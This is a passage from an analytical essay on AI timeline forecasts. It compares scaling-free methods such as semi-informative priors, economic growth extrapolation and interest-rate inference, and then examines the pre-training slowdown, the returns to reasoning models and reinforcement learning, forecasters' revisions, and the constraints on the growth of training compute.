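Some of the original publications gave a probability by a certain year, and others gave a median. To compare them, the reviewers fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with a long tail, to each source's pairs of year and probability, and read the missing values off the curve. This can distort a forecast. Karnofsky had written only that the chance of transformative AI by 2036 was above 10%, but the curve fitted to his figures for later dates gives 24% by 2030. The models also define their milestones differently, and the fitting can't correct for that.

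Eight Epoch staff members then judged how likely each model's assumptions were to be essentially right, and their average answers set the weights. The weighted average of all five models has a median of 2089. Without Cotra's model, the same weights give about an 11% chance by 2050, compared with 47% from her model alone. The whole brain emulation model has the next earliest median, and it also uses projections of compute.

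### Counting insights and scanning brains

The insights-based model assumes that AI requires a certain number of discoveries. Its builders counted past discoveries at least as important as the LSTM, a neural network design from the 1990s, and fitted a straight line to the count since 1945. They then chose a probability distribution for the share of the necessary discoveries that researchers have already made. If discoveries continue at a constant rate, the total since 1945 will roughly double between 2023 and 2100. The table's 15% for 2100 is therefore about the probability that twice as many discoveries would be enough.

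This method doesn't use chips or spending, so it avoids both the input and the conversion assumptions. It assumes instead that insights arrive at a steady rate regardless of how many people are looking for them, and its answer depends mostly on the guess about how many insights are needed. Epoch's staff gave it almost no weight. It predicts a long wait because its distribution allows for the possibility that researchers have found only a small fraction of the insights needed.

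Whole brain emulation means simulating a human brain in enough detail that the simulation thinks as the person did. The model estimates when four things will be ready: the hardware, a project with enough money to buy it, scanners with enough resolution, and enough neuroscience to interpret the scans. Emulation arrives when the last of them is ready. If each independently had a 70% chance of being ready by 2050, the chance of having all four would be 24%, close to the 25% in the table. Fast progress in scanning would probably speed up neuroscience too, so the true chance is likely to be higher than a model that treats the four as independent would give.

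The brain emulation model depends on hardware and funding, so it still assumes that compute keeps growing, but it doesn't assume that more compute produces better learning. Its endpoint is also the least doubtful of any method here, since a working copy of a human brain would be generally intelligent. Epoch suggests treating the model's date as a rough upper limit in case machine learning fails or progresses very slowly.

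### Treating each year as a failed attempt

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since learned only how much effort went into the field each year and that nobody has built AGI. He asks what probability that person should give to AGI by a given date.

In the simplest version each calendar year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success. The forecaster chooses a first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first year, and lowers it after every failure. With Davidson's preferred settings, if the first-trial probability is 1/N and n trials have failed, the chance that the next one succeeds is

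1 / (N + n)

Davidson's central value for N is 300. By the end of 2020, 64 years had failed, so the chance for 2021 was 1/364. The chance of failing in all 16 years up to 2036 is

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379

which is 95.8%, because each denominator cancels the next numerator. The chance of AGI by 2036 is the remaining 4.2%, and the median is about the year 2383.

The first-trial probability matters more than any other input. Laplace's rule of succession, the classic formula for this kind of problem, effectively sets it at 1/2. That gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, but it also implies that researchers in 1956 had a 91% chance of building AGI within ten years. Davidson instead looked at comparable efforts. For example, he listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields eventually reached, with a median time of 75 years, and allowed for the failures missing from the list. He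 also used the rate at which mathematicians solve famous conjectures, about 1 in 170 per year. He thought all these comparisons were weak and favoured a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, which gives a 1.5% to 9% chance by 2036.

A reader commenting on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a summary of the report, called the method useless because AI research has no clear-cut "first trial" whose probability anyone could estimate. Davidson argues that the trials are only a convenient way to produce a probability distribution over the total effort AGI needs, and that the distribution can be reasonable even if research doesn't work like repeated coin tosses. That answers the objection, but the forecaster still has to guess how hard AGI looked in 1956.

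The calendar version avoids all three scaling assumptions. It assumes instead that a year of research in 2026 is as likely to produce AGI as a year in 1966, and it ignores other results, so it counts the years of progress after GPT-3, 2021 to 2026, as six more failures. Adding them lowers the yearly chance from 1/364 to 1/370 and the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 2.6%.

### The versions that bring the trend back

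In another version, Davidson defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far. AI research was growing by about 11% a year, judging by published papers, while American research as a whole had grown by 4.3% a year, so trials were accumulating unusually fast in AI. This raised his central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%.

In another version, a trial is a 1% increase in the compute of the largest training run. With the same initial assumption about how hard AGI would be, Davidson's estimate rose to about 10%. He raised it to 15%, mainly by giving half the weight to a count of trials that starts only when developers could afford about as much compute as a brain uses in two weeks.

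Switching from calendar years to compute is the cleanest test in this section because it changes only the unit of effort and keeps the framework and the starting guess the same. Adding the compute trend more than doubles the probability.

Davidson's compute projections were also too low. In his cautious case, the largest training run of 2036 would cost $100 million, with compute 100 times cheaper than in 2020. That run would use about 6.5×10²⁶ FLOP, and Grok 4 used about 5×10²⁶ in 2025. Each 1% increase in compute counts as one trial, and a tenfold increase contains 231 of them, so in five years developers had used nearly all the trials he expected by 2036.

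His central settings imply a first-trial probability of about 1 in 6,300 for compute. The table uses that figure and about 4,800 failed trials from 1956 to Grok 4. Only the growth of the largest training run after Grok 4 varies.

| Growth after 2025 | New trials by 2036 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 5x a year | about 1,780 | 14% |
| 2.5x a year | about 1,010 | 8% |
| none | 0 | 0% |

This version depends on the input assumption more completely than Cotra's model does. In her model, better algorithms could still close the gap after compute stopped growing, but here no growth means no trials and so no chance of success. This version also makes a form of the conversion assumption, because it treats each 1% increase as equally likely to produce AGI.

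Davidson's overall forecast gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. It began with 30% of the weight on each of the three versions and 10% on AGI being impossible. So although Epoch classed the forecast as an outside view, meaning one that uses broad historical rates instead of details about AI, it already includes some of the compute trend.

### Extending the growth of the world economy

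Over thousands of years, the world economy has tended to grow faster as it has become larger. More people and wealth produce more ideas, which raise output, and higher output supports more people and research. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020, Open Philanthropy) fits a model of this process to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In the best fit, output becomes infinite in a specific year, with a median estimate of 2047 and a 95% range of 16 years either side.

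Roodman takes the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the long-run pattern is unstable, not as a literal forecast. He thinks something must change before the formula breaks down, and that AI is the most plausible cause of a new acceleration. Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* gives the forecast in finite terms, as a 50% chance that the world economy will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043.

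This method uses no figures for chips, algorithms or test scores, yet its 2047 is within a few years of Cotra's original median. That looks like the independent support that the other methods fail to give, but the fit has been getting worse. Near the end, Roodman's curve is roughly

output ∝ 1 / (2047 − year)^1.8

so output should grow by about 1.8 / (2047 − year) annually. From 2000 to 2019 the curve implies growth by a factor of 2.5, but output only doubled. For 2026 it implies growth of more than 8%, when the actual rate is about 3%. Roodman reported the problem himself. Growth since 1990 had been slower and steadier than the model predicted from earlier history, and 19th-century growth had been faster. His 16-year margin leaves out the possibility that the model has the wrong form.

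An older extrapolation broke down decades before its projected date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to two thousand years of population data and projected an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026, choosing the exact day as a joke. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

Growth extrapolation therefore avoids the input and conversion assumptions, but it relies on a different trend, which has also weakened. To turn the result into an AI timeline, a forecaster must also assume that AI will cause the next acceleration. The phase-transition model in Epoch's table depends on the same assumption. It builds on the economist Robin Hanson's work on abrupt changes in the pace of growth, including Hanson (2000), and estimates how many times the economy will double before the next such change. Its forecast is much later than Roodman's,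 although both start from long-run economic history.

A later Open Philanthropy report on explosive growth argues more modestly that economic growth has sped up greatly over history, and that 120 years of steady growth is too short a period to rule out another increase in the growth rate. This is a reason to keep some probability on a transformation without scaling, but it doesn't indicate when one would happen.

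### What interest rates imply

People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. If either belief were common, fewer people would lend and interest rates would rise. In January 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this argument to infer what financial markets expected of AI. They started from a standard formula:

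r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate (after inflation); ρ is how much people discount the future, including for their chance of dying; g is expected growth; and σ is how strongly people prefer steady consumption. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

They then put a smoothed version of Cotra's 2022 probabilities into a model that allows for uncertainty. If transformative AI arrives in a given year, the model assumes an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30% and a 15% chance that humanity dies out. The model gives a 30-year real rate of 5.9%, against 2.8% without transformative AI. The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. A 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years would have raised the model's rate by 6.5 percentage points, and the real rates in their data had never gone above 5%. They concluded that investors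 thought transformative AI within ten years was very unlikely.

The method does not depend on any of the three scaling assumptions. It assumes that bond prices reflect the available information and that the formula describes how investors respond to AI. Chow and colleagues defended the first assumption by pointing out that anyone who knew that rates were too low could make a lot of money by betting on higher rates.

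Later work has mostly challenged the formula. In Maresca (2025), *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, households compete for wealth before AI arrives because the richest will control more of the automated labour, and interest rates rise substantially. In a newer model by the same economist, the risk-free rate instead falls to near zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). If that model is right, low rates are compatible with short timelines.

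The predicted rise also does not appear in the data. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) studies US government bonds around 30 releases of major AI models. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters moved their AGI date earlier.

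In the simplest model, that means investors came to expect slower growth in consumption or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. But yields could also fall if the gains from AI go to wealthy households that save most of their income, or if investors think AI will improve the government's finances. Andrews and Farboodi say they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data. They also cite Björkegren, who found that yields rise around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Because the direction of the effect is disputed, the low rates of 2022 are much weaker evidence for long timelines than they first seemed.

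The bond study also casts doubt on how independent investors' expectations are of other forecasts. If investors revise their expectations when a new model comes out, they are reacting to the same capability trend that other forecasters extrapolate.

### Do these methods ignore the best evidence?

One objection is that most scaling-free methods give late dates because they leave out what we know about AI. Davidson accepts this about his own framework, which excludes evidence about how close AGI is and how fast researchers are approaching it. He says that for some people this is the most important evidence available, and he intends his results as a starting point for forecasters to update.

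This makes Epoch's weighted average hard to interpret. Averaging makes sense for competing accounts of how the world works, one of which might be true. A forecast that adds evidence to a prior doesn't compete with that prior, so averaging the two gives the evidence too little weight, as when a doctor averages a patient's test result with the rate of the disease in the general population.

The prior is more useful for showing how strong later evidence has to be. Davidson's calendar version gave 4.2% for AGI by 2036. To get from there to 50%, a forecaster must believe that what has happened since 2020 was about 23 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. Davidson found it hard to justify a first-trial probability above 1/50, and even that gives only 12%, from which reaching 50% takes a factor of about seven.

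Such factors are possible. Few people in 2020 expected machines to complete programming tasks that take people 12 hours, and that could reasonably count as strong evidence that AGI is near. But the strength of this evidence depends on whether better performance at programming leads to AGI and whether the improvement will continue, so a forecaster who uses it still needs the endpoint and conversion assumptions.

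The late dates are therefore weak evidence against forecasts based on scaling, because a method that ignores AI progress would give a late date even if scaling were about to produce AGI. These dates do show how much short timelines depend on recent progress and the expectation that it will continue.

Forecasts that leave out scaling are also too pessimistic for someone who stops believing that scaling will continue. Today's systems would still exist and researchers could keep improving them, so the right probability would lie somewhere between the calendar version's 2.6% and the scaling forecast. None of the methods in Epoch's table was designed to estimate it.

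## Has a scaling trend already broken?

From 2023 to the autumn of 2026, the trends that people group as "scaling" no longer moved together. The best models stopped using far more training compute than earlier ones, and chip sales grew more slowly, but test scores rose faster than before. Forecasters revised their predicted dates several times in those years, so we can compare their revisions with what had changed.

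### GPT-4.5 and the smaller GPT-5

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. In post-training, developers improve the model for particular purposes, such as following instructions or solving problems. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), pre-training usually took about 100 times as much compute as post-training until 2024. OpenAI had also trained each new numbered GPT model with about 100 times as much compute as the one before.

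In late 2024 news outlets reported that the newest very large models were improving less than their developers had hoped, and some headlines declared scaling dead. OpenAI released one of these models, GPT-4.5, in February 2025. According to Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI had to train it across several clusters of chips because no single cluster was big enough. Customers paid 10 to 15 times as much to use it as to use GPT-4o. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, published by the AI news site Transformer, Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he thinks OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 to be worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, Claude 3.6 Sonnet. He calls this "a big disaster" from OpenAI's perspective.

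The conversion assumption seems to have held for pre-training through GPT-4.5, even though the product disappointed. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months of 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They differed greatly in compute and probably little in algorithms, so their scores show roughly how much extra pre-training improves a model. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* extends that trend to GPT-4.5, which used about ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, and finds that GPT-4.5 scored on or above it. GPT-4.5 also beat Claude 3.6 Sonnet on the ECI, by 137.6 to 134.3. OpenAI's problem was that the same money bought larger gains elsewhere.

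Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, though the exact figures are uncertain. According to Transformer, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue the old pattern. It still scored 150 on the ECI, 12 points higher than GPT-4.5.

Epoch's explanation starts with new post-training techniques that appeared around September 2024. With these, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, and developers could cut pre-training about tenfold without losing performance. For example, a model that needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could now perform as well with $20 million of pre-training and the same post-training. Using the techniques on a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken OpenAI more experiments, training data and time.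 OpenAI applied them to a smaller model because Anthropic was ahead in coding and customers had been waiting for a "GPT-5" since 2023.

More than one company made this decision. According to Epoch, most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Growth of 5x a year would have reached about 56 times GPT-4's compute by the end of that period. Epoch's 5x trend did continue, but it tracks the models trained with the most compute, which were often not the best. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly beat its rivals. So training compute stayed on trend for the largest runs but not for most of the models that set capability records.

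Epoch AI gives two Chinese models from mid-2025, DeepSeek's updated R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, ECI scores of 142.0 and 140.6, both above GPT-4.5. A comment on *How To Update if Pre-Training is Dead* estimates that they used 100 to 200 times less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5, though the gap narrows a little once the commenter allows for more efficient designs. Kimi K2 is the more striking case because it isn't a reasoning model, so better data and algorithms must account for much of its score.

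### How reasoning models replaced bigger pre-training runs

The new techniques rely on reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful reasoning more likely. This requires additional compute both during training, to generate and learn from the attempts, and each time a user has the model reason through a question.

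Both are forms of compute scaling, because more computation still improves performance. In 2024 most of OpenAI's compute went to experiments rather than to final training runs or customers, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and training rose about 80%, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final training run was smaller. Scaling therefore appears to have fallen if it is measured by the final run alone, even though the research budget grew.

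The ECI frontier sped up to 14 points a year during this shift, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. But the 6 averages a slow period and a much faster one. In Epoch AI's table, the best score rose only from 126.2 to 127.6 between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. The best score of a model without reasoning then rose 10 points in under 11 months, reaching 137.6 with GPT-4.5. That is about 11 points a year, not far below the rate for reasoning models.

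Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also puts the change before reasoning models. It dates a 90% acceleration in the ECI to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning model. GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points, so nobody can date the change precisely. Still, reasoning was probably one of several improvements in 2024, and the contrast between 14 and 6 overstates how much it contributed.

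Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration on four measures by fitting eight kinds of curve to early data and checking how well each predicted later results. On the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML, is a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and it showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not targeted. Epoch had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, so it could have missed a real change. But the result fits the view that gains are largest where a program can check the answer.

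### Ord's argument that the gains will cost more

The philosopher Toby Ord wrote in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that the growth of pre-training, the most important trend in modern AI, had "stalled out". He argues that its replacement works less well than it seems to, because most of the improvement comes from letting models think for longer. For example, he compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the earlier model it was probably based on. When both wrote answers of the same length, the reasoning model was only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from reasoning about 30 times as long, which a company pays for every time someone uses the model.

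Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates the returns from charts that OpenAI published with its reasoning models. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, using 100 times as much compute when running the model raised the score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At about half the rate of improvement, the full rise from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much training compute. OpenAI's chart for o3 is roughly consistent with this, showing a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

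Companies accepted these poor returns because they started out using so little compute for reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total by only about 9%. The table continues these tenfold increases, with pre-training compute set to 1. Ord estimates that each step down the table improves the model about as much as letting it reason three times as long.

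| Reinforcement learning compute | Total training compute | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09x |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8x |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5x |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2x |

xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4, in July 2025, suggested that the company had already reached the third row. Ord thought in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind. He estimated that developers had by then increased reinforcement learning a millionfold while at most doubling the cost of training, and that another millionfold increase would cost a million times as much. He expected perhaps "another jump or two" before cheap growth ended. Ord (2025), in *How well does RL scale?*, concluded that this "lengthens timelines".

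Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with Ord that, for tasks a model can already solve by thinking longer, extra compute at the time of use is often more cost-effective than more reinforcement learning. But it disputes how long the inference cost lasts and how well Ord's charts measure the returns.

Epoch estimates that the price of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly 5x to 10x a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens (words or parts of words) of output to solve 27% of the FrontierMath problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the saving was about 3x in eight months. If prices fall 5x to 10x a year, a model that can do a job but costs ten times too much becomes affordable after 12 to 17 months. High prices would therefore delay an AI milestone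 defined by cost, such as LEAP's definition of AGI, but not by decades. Epoch adds that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of the small, cheap models behind some of these savings, and that such models seem more brittle.

Epoch points out that Ord estimated the slopes for returns from a few data points, and that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axis of the original chart. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In a study at much smaller scale, one reinforcement learning method improved more than twice as fast as another as compute increased. If developers doubled the slope that Ord measured, 100 times as much reinforcement learning would produce the gain that takes 10,000 times as much at his slope.

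Ord and Epoch disagree widely about how much reinforcement learning improves models. Ord estimates that a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute is worth about as much as a hundredfold increase in pre-training compute. Tripling reinforcement learning would then be worth only about 1.4 times as much pre-training, whereas Epoch had said that tripling post-training was at least as good as tripling pre-training. Part of the difference is probably that Epoch counted the benefits of longer reasoning, while Ord counted the compute it uses separately. Epoch's objections weaken Ord's figure of 10,000, which is only a rough estimate, but they don't affect the arithmetic in the table. Once reinforcement learning uses more compute than pre-training, a further tenfold increase requires nearly ten times as much total training compute, however much it improves the model.

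### Chip supply

Growth in new chip capacity slowed at about the same time, for different reasons. It was roughly 6x in 2023 because of a rush to buy Nvidia's H100 after ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has been about 2.5x a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips reaches customers.

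A fall in sales growth from 6x to 2.5x a year affects developers gradually because they keep the chips they already have. If sales had been growing 6x a year, then grew 2.5x a year, and nobody retired any chips, the total stock would still grow 3.9x in the first year after the change, 2.9x in the second and 2.6x in the third. Any effect on capability would come even later, after companies had used the chips for experiments and training. The rise in ECI during 2024 and 2025 is therefore weak evidence that the supply of chips doesn't matter.

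Other supply trends held up or improved. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3x a year, so the biggest sites have grown faster than chip sales. Epoch AI also finds that performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Companies also got more from their computing capacity, which grew 2.6x in a year while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

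### How the AI Futures authors revised their dates

For years, Kokotajlo and Lifland have published their AGI forecasts and their reasons for changing them. The table gives their median dates for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The dates up to January 2026 come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. For April 2026, the group said only that these medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half, so those entries are approximate.

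| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| February to April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

In November 2026 the group's authors gave chances of between 35% and 65% that such an AI would arrive before 2028.

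The pre-training slowdown appears once in these explanations. When Kokotajlo moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, he mainly credited an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gaps between doing well on benchmarks and doing the job. He added that the argument probably convinced him because of "events like the pretraining slowdown". The slowdown therefore accounts for at most a year of delay, and he did not separate its effect from the argument's.

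Kokotajlo gave other reasons for his later moves. In August 2025 he moved his date to the end of 2029 after talking to the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had just written that AI was improving somewhat faster than its historical rate but without very large jumps. In November Kokotajlo said that events were running somewhat slower than the *AI 2027* scenario. Both reasons rest on evidence about capability, but he was comparing that evidence with the very fast progress he had expected. The ECI was rising faster in those months than it had in 2023, so a forecaster who had only extended the older trend would have moved the date earlier.

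Lifland's dates moved mainly because his models changed. He moved his date slightly earlier in April 2025, when both versions of the *AI 2027* model gave early dates for a superhuman coder. In July he pushed it back two years after correcting mistakes in the model and seeing evidence of "downlift", meaning that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. In November he moved it to 2035 because of early results from the group's next model. Only the downlift was new evidence about AI, while the other changes came from the group working out what its own assumptions implied. Neither he nor Kokotajlo cited chip supply.

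The reversal in early 2026 came from a mix of new evidence, new measurements and new judgements. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The new evidence was that Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 continued the fast time-horizon trend, and that sales of Anthropic's coding tool had reached $2.5 billion a year within nine months of its release.

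Kokotajlo and Lifland also shortened their estimates of how long the time horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 respectively. METR's larger set of tasks had by itself shortened the measured doubling time by about a month, so much of this revision may reflect a better test and not faster models. Kokotajlo also reduced his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years of work to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him. On a plain exponential trend with a four-month doubling time, that reduction brings the automated coder's projected arrival forward by about six months without any change in the trend.

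The November 2026 revision came much closer to relying on evidence alone. Lifland and colleagues kept their model and its parameter ranges unchanged, and discarded the simulated futures that didn't match METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. The remaining futures gave a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. When they also required the futures to show a smaller speed-up in May, the dates moved later, because the speed-up was then growing more slowly than in most of the futures that passed the first test.

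But the evidence is open to dispute. Naam notes that much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from catching up with its rivals. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR was confident that training compute was not the cause, though spending on experiments or on running AI agents could have been. thezvi suspects that many people who changed their forecasts that month were "fixing their failure to update previously". If so, the report prompted those changes more than it justified them.

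### Can developers make this switch only once?

The slowdown in pre-training did not cause a matching slowdown in capability, which is good evidence that "scaling" is several trends and that one can weaken while others make up for it. A method whose only input was the compute of the final training run would have underestimated GPT-5. But total compute for research and training kept growing throughout, so this period provides little evidence about what would happen if it stopped.

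The switch may also have produced only a one-time gain. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of pre-training compute and grows tenfold every four months, a rate Epoch AI considers possible, it catches up with pre-training after eight months. In September 2025 Epoch judged that growth in post-training could not last for "much more than a year", and Ord's view is similar. Epoch expected developers to then return to larger training runs, using the data centres they had been building, while Ord expected compute to become less effective at making models more intelligent.

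A year later, growth in the ECI frontier had not slowed. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, a gain of about 15 points a year. This result is consistent with both predictions. Ord had allowed for another jump or two, and developers may have returned to larger pre-training runs as Epoch expected. Lifland and colleagues mention a rumoured "pretraining overhang", meaning that companies had gained room for larger pre-training runs, which could speed up progress in 2026. Developers no longer publish enough about their training to show which explanation is right.

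METR's investigation of Anthropic is the best evidence that the gains aren't about to run out. According to the report, as quoted by thezvi, METR saw no sign that algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments would significantly limit progress in the next 12 months. METR also said its understanding of these limits had changed several times as it learned more, and Anthropic redacted the report's analysis of them.

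Epoch estimates that the new techniques replaced about 10x of pre-training, which is equivalent to 1.4 years of growth in training compute at 5x a year. If the switch turns out to be a one-time gain, developers would have received that growth early. A forecaster who treated it as a lasting change in pace could be off by more than 1.4 years. A milestone 30 ECI points beyond today's best model is a little over two years away at 14 points a year and five years away at 6.

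## What could end fast compute growth, and could software make up for it?

Developers switched from bigger pre-training runs to reinforcement learning while their total compute was still growing. Training compute for the largest models has grown 5x a year, while the computing power of newly sold chips grows only 2.5x a year, so growth in training compute has to slow eventually.

### How training compute outruns chip supply

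The compute in a training run depends on how many chips it uses, how fast they are and how long it lasts. If chip sales keep growing 2.5x a year, the world's stock of AI computing power will grow at about the same rate. For the largest run to grow 5x a year, it also has to last longer or use a larger share of that stock. Epoch AI estimates that runs have lengthened by about 1.4x a year since 2020. If that continues, the largest run's share of the stock has to rise by about 43% a year, since 5 / (2.5 × 1.4) ≈ 1.43.

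According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a forecast that Google DeepMind commissioned, a single frontier run used about 2.5% of installed AI chips while it was running. The table uses this as the 2025 figure and shows the share the largest run would need if training compute kept growing 5x a year and installed chips 2.5x.

| Year | Runs keep getting longer | Runs stop getting longer after 2027 |
|---|---|---|
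| 2025 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 2026 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| 2027 | 5% | 5% |
| 2028 | 7% | 10% |
| 2029 | 10% | 20% |
| 2030 | 15% | 41% |

In the right-hand column, by 2032 a single run would need more chips than the world has. The growth rates in *AI in 2030* are slightly lower, at 4x to 5x for training compute and 2.3x for chips. If training compute grew 4x and runs didn't get longer, a single run's share of the world's chips in 2030 would still be about 40%.

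### Why runs can't keep getting longer

Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. Starting early gives more time to train, but starting late lets the developer use better chips and algorithms. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, a run that lasts D years and ends on that date has an effective compute proportional to

D · e^(−gD)

The best run length is D = 1/g, where g is the continuous yearly growth rate. Epoch AI uses growth rates of 3x a year for algorithms and 1.35x for chip performance per dollar. Together they give 4.05x, so g is about 1.4 and the best length is about 8.6 months. A longer run would achieve more if it started later.

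Epoch estimates that the limit on training run length is between 6 and 14 months. On the current trend, runs would reach it around May 2027, with a 90% interval of August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so that growth would slow if runs stopped getting longer. Developers could compensate by adding chips faster or by spreading a run over several data centres.

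The limit may come earlier in practice. In a 2025 podcast, Sevilla and Edelman, who lead Epoch AI and its data work respectively, said companies don't want to wait that long because they still have to fine-tune the model and turn it into a product after pre-training, and competitors are moving quickly. Three to six months seemed to them a reasonable length for a training run. Without longer runs, they estimated that training compute would grow 2.5x to 3x a year, and they thought growth had probably already fallen below 5x.

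Epoch's published trend is still 5x growth a year, but that is an average since 2020. It could hide a recent slowdown, because developers of closed models have disclosed little about training compute since early 2025. Sevilla and Edelman expected a run of 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, which would require growth of only 2.9x a year from Grok 4's 5×10²⁶ in 2025. Growth of 5x a year would give about 1.6×10³⁰.

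### Why laboratories can't keep taking a larger share

A company can train only on chips it owns or rents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, or 10% to 15% of the AI computing power then in operation. A training run that needs 2.5% of the world's chips would take about a fifth of OpenAI's, and one that needs 10% would take most or all of them.

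OpenAI's compute grew about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. In Epoch's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute, and their share grows by a third every year, doubling in about two and a half years and reaching roughly 80% within five. If the two companies were equal, each would then have 40%, just enough for the single 2030 run in the table, with nothing left for experiments or customers. A trend of 5x a year could therefore last until about 2028, but lasting to 2030 would probably require much faster chip production.

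Once the leading companies have most of the world's chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total. Epoch calculates that keeping up 4x growth would then require capital spending on AI to more than double every year, even with cheaper chips. Spending is already close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output, so three more doublings would take it to about 7%. The large cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. Epoch concludes that the growth can't continue unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth, but it sees no reason to expect compute growth to stop suddenly in 2029.

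### Longer lead times

Epoch AI also argued in 2025 that compute growth would slow because larger projects take longer to build. A developer that needs a few thousand chips can rent them within days, but one that needs millions may have to wait for a new chip factory to be built.

| Compute investment by one developer | What it requires | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| under $30 million | renting chips | almost none |
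| $30 million to $1 billion | buying chips | about 6 months |
| $3 billion | a new data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | a very large data centre and its power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | major upgrades to a chip factory | about 2 years |
| $300 billion | a new advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

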